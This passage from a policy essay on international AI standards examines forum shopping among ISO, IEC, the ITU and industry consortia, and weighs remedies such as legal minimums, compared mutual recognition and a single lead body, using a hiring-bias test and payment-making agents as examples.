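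Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, hardly take part. Interviewees attribute this to a lack of tradition and incentive, since a language model works without an international standard on bias. These developers work with the faster groups instead. A company that can satisfy its customers with a consortium's document has no need to argue for a weaker text at ISO, though these developers may not be looking for weaker rules.

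### Settled matters for formal bodies, detail for faster groups

Roberts and Ziosi consider letting newer groups replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost to the IETF's. They reject the idea for AI because internet standards helped companies connect, whereas most AI standards limit harm and need outside pressure to work. They also doubt that ISO should rely more on its fast-track procedures, which would still be slow compared with AI development and would make it easier for companies to get a text approved with little scrutiny.

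One proposal is for formal bodies to handle well-established matters, mainly how organisations should manage AI, while faster groups write the technical detail. For example, an ISO standard might require a company to test a model for bias before release, and MLCommons could supply the test. MLCommons already has a formal link to ISO and IEC's AI committees, but the AI safety institutes' links appear weak.

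Roberts and Ziosi argue that this division would leave fewer opportunities for forum shopping. A company can't choose between ISO and a consortium if they no longer write rival documents. But the argument rests on Henning and Pratt's theory, and the interviews don't test it. Companies could also shift their forum shopping to the technical details.

The hiring program in the earlier example shortlisted 12% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones, a ratio of 60%. Suppose an ISO standard requires companies to pass "a recognised test" for bias, and two consortia publish tests. One uses the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination. The other accepts any ratio above 50%. The program fails the first test but passes the second, so the company can choose the second and still comply with the ISO standard.

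ISO could prevent this by naming the acceptable tests or setting the limit itself. It would then have to settle a moral question, and many of the interviewees doubted that standards bodies were equipped to do that. One ISO/IEC report on bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

### What ISO, IEC and the ITU do together

The three organisations already run several joint programmes, but most of these can't decide what goes into a standard.

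| Joint programme | Output | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC only) | Most ISO/IEC standards on AI | The content of drafts, subject to national bodies' votes |
| Standardization Programme Coordination Group | 39 recommendations by January 2025, and a map of existing work | Nothing binding; each organisation's technical board decides |
| AI standards summits | The Seoul Statement of December 2025 | General commitments |
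| AI Standards Exchange Database | Links to over 800 documents by March 2026 | How to describe and update the entries |
| Multimedia authenticity collaboration | Two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes | No requirements so far |

The coordination group is the body most directly responsible for dealing with duplication. It reviews proposals for whole new fields of work, which usually involve a new committee or study group. Terms of reference published by the ITU give the group two weeks to decide whether a proposal concerns more than one organisation and to recommend how those organisations should cooperate. The proposal can go to a members' vote during those two weeks.

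By January 2025 the group had reviewed 79 proposals, 53 of which interested more than one organisation, according to the ITU (2025). The boards took up 22 of the group's 39 recommendations. The ITU says this number is low because some proposals did not go ahead, and that organisations might put proposals on hold or merge them into existing work. Some duplication may therefore have ended this way, but the ITU does not credit the group with stopping any particular project. The latest batch included two AI proposals. The group pointed the one on telecoms networks towards two ISO/IEC committees, and the one on watermarking led to the multimedia authenticity collaboration.

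The group also helped expose a failure of coordination. In 2025 ISO and IEC were planning a joint committee on smart communities, a subject the ITU had worked on since 2015. The ITU complained in its *LS/o on Collaboration and Coordination on Smart and Sustainable Communities* (2025) that nobody had told it about the plan, although the idea had long been under discussion. It found out from a document that had gone through the coordination group. The incident did not concern AI, but it shows that the group depends on organisations sharing their plans early.

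Since then the group has turned its list of existing work into an interactive map. ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 82* (2026) "strongly" advises anyone proposing new work to check this map first. The same notice requires proposers, from October 2026, to explain how they will consider the effects of gender on their subject, so ISO can evidently make such steps mandatory.

The summits are even less likely to affect a requirement. At the Seoul summit the three organisations committed to considering AI's social context, understanding how standards affect human rights, including more people, and helping to build AI skills. The full text in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) contains no commitment to divide subjects or keep a minimum level of safety. The following week, an ITU group notified SC 42 that it was starting a report on trust in AI agents, but the notice gave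 SC 42 no power over the project (ITU's *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI*, 2025).

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes a database of standards that lists each document's title, publisher, status and subject, with a link to the publisher's page. Standards bodies choose which documents to submit. The database makes overlaps easier to spot, but users can't search it for standards that require a person to approve payments, or use it to tell which of two standards is stricter. If entries listed mandatory requirements by hazard, regulators could find the weaker standard, but so could companies looking for the easiest one to meet.

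None of these programmes is known to have stopped a duplicate AI project or raised a safety requirement, though a database could not be expected to do either. Stopping duplication isn't always the aim. In a presentation, the coordination group accepted that some overlap could be appropriate if organisations planned it, and said it sought to avoid "conflicting requirements" (ITU). Two standards can differ in strictness without conflicting, because a company that meets the stricter one often meets the other.

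### A legal minimum

A legislature can let companies choose a standard but set a minimum result they must reach under any of them. If the law required the older group's rate to be at least 80% of the younger group's, the hiring program would violate it even after passing the lenient consortium's test, so the company would gain nothing by choosing that test. The EU's AI Act works in a similar way, though its minimum is a duty to reduce risk rather than a number.

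The main drawback is that a good minimum is hard to write. In the hiring trial, the company could meet the 80% rule by shortlisting 320 of the 2,000 older applicants, 80 fewer than it would at equal rates, and then stop improving. A higher minimum would protect more people but would also fail more programs whose uneven results have a fair explanation. A numerical minimum also suits some systems better than others. An inspector can count a hiring program's decisions, but a chatbot produces text, and experts don't agree on what a fair answer looks like.

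Minimum requirements also differ between countries. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to use under British equality law. So an international standards body could not write one limit for everyone. Trade law leaves governments considerable freedom to set their own limits, but exporters would have to keep track of them all.

Companies that would have to change their products are the most likely to oppose a legal minimum, and Colorado's repeal suggests that they can win. A legislature competing for investment may also hesitate to act alone. But a legal minimum is the only one of these remedies that works when a company does not want to cooperate, if someone enforces it.

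### Mutual recognition after a published comparison

Under mutual recognition, two governments agree that a product that meets one country's rules may also be sold in the other. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already asks members to consider accepting one another's regulations as equivalent if they achieve the same aims. If governments applied mutual recognition carelessly to AI standards, they would formally permit forum shopping.

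Suppose country A's standard requires agents to ask before paying and to keep logs, while country B's requires them to keep logs and to identify their owners. If each country accepts the other's standard as a whole, each loses a protection that it used to require. A company can follow A's standard everywhere, and hotels in country B can no longer find out who owns an agent that made a false booking. Another company can follow B's standard everywhere and stop asking customers in country A before its agents spend their money.

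A published comparison of the two standards would prevent this. Officials would list the hazards, set the mandatory provisions side by side, and recognise only those that match. In this example only the logging provisions match, so a company that follows A's standard would have to add owner identification before selling in B, but would not have to pay to prove its logging again. The European Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act in this way and refused to accept the standard.

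Comparing standards takes time, and the results soon go out of date. Comparing five standards with one another takes ten comparisons, though comparing each with a common list of hazards would take only five. Officials would have to repeat the work whenever a standard changed, and MCP alone is now due to have two new versions a year. They would also have to check how auditors apply vague provisions that match on paper.

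*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report that Google's charitable arm paid for, favours deliberate overlap between countries' rules, partly to stop multinational companies from shopping for a regulator. It also favours making certification a "unifying layer" across different rules, which would help companies that don't know which standard to follow. But a certificate that everyone accepts protects people only as well as the requirements behind it, so those requirements would have to be compared first.

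Sponsors whose standard looked weak in the comparison would probably resist, as would companies that had already paid for certification under it. Standards bodies might also object, because ISO sells its texts and the ITU limits access to many drafts to its members. Strict regulators could worry about political pressure to call two standards equivalent for the sake of a trade deal.

### A single lead body

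Governments could instead give one organisation the authority to decide who writes each standard, or to write them all. This already happens on a small scale. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes SC 42 as the focal point for AI within ISO and IEC, and its parent committee maintains that joint work "helps to avoid duplication and conflict" (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). SC 42 has no authority outside ISO and IEC, so it can't tell the ITU or the IETF to drop a project. The EU goes further by controlling which standards count under its own law.

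A worldwide lead body would make it much harder to move a rejected proposal elsewhere, and a consumer group with one expert would know where to send that person. But every lobbyist would also know where to go, and a company that won there would win everywhere. Delays would also do more damage, because no other body could fill the gap. Europe's late standards helped to postpone its rules for high-risk AI, and a worldwide body could cause the same problem in many countries at once. Cihon, Maas and Kemp were cautious about centralisation for similar reasons.

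It is hard to think of a lead body that the others would accept. The United States is unlikely to accept the ITU after trying in Doha to restrict its AI work, and the Internet Society also opposes a larger role for the agency. Many developing countries would object to an industry foundation, where they have no vote. The maintainers of MCP could ignore any lead body unless a law or their largest users required them to follow it.

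### Reasons to keep several bodies

Some people would rather keep the competition among standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that having many institutions can increase flexibility and expertise. For example, a lead body with the power to stop rival work on internet standards might have stopped the IETF's protocols in favour of ISO's, at a time when nobody could have been sure which would work better.

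The same argument applies to agents, since the MCP and A2A protocols handle users' approval differently. This difference can serve as an experiment only if companies report mistaken purchases under both protocols in the same way, so that engineers can learn which method prevents more of them.

Competition among standards bodies does less for people and businesses that are affected by a standard but don't choose it. A hotel that receives false bookings can't switch its customers' agents to another protocol, and a rejected job applicant can't choose which bias test the employer uses. They need a minimum of safety that doesn't depend on what the adopter prefers.

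A legal minimum, unlike a lead body, allows standards bodies to compete. If a law required every agent that makes bookings to have an owner whom the hotel could trace, the IETF, the ITU and China's standards administration could still offer different ways to meet that requirement. Companies could choose the cheapest or fastest, and the hotel would still know whom to bill.
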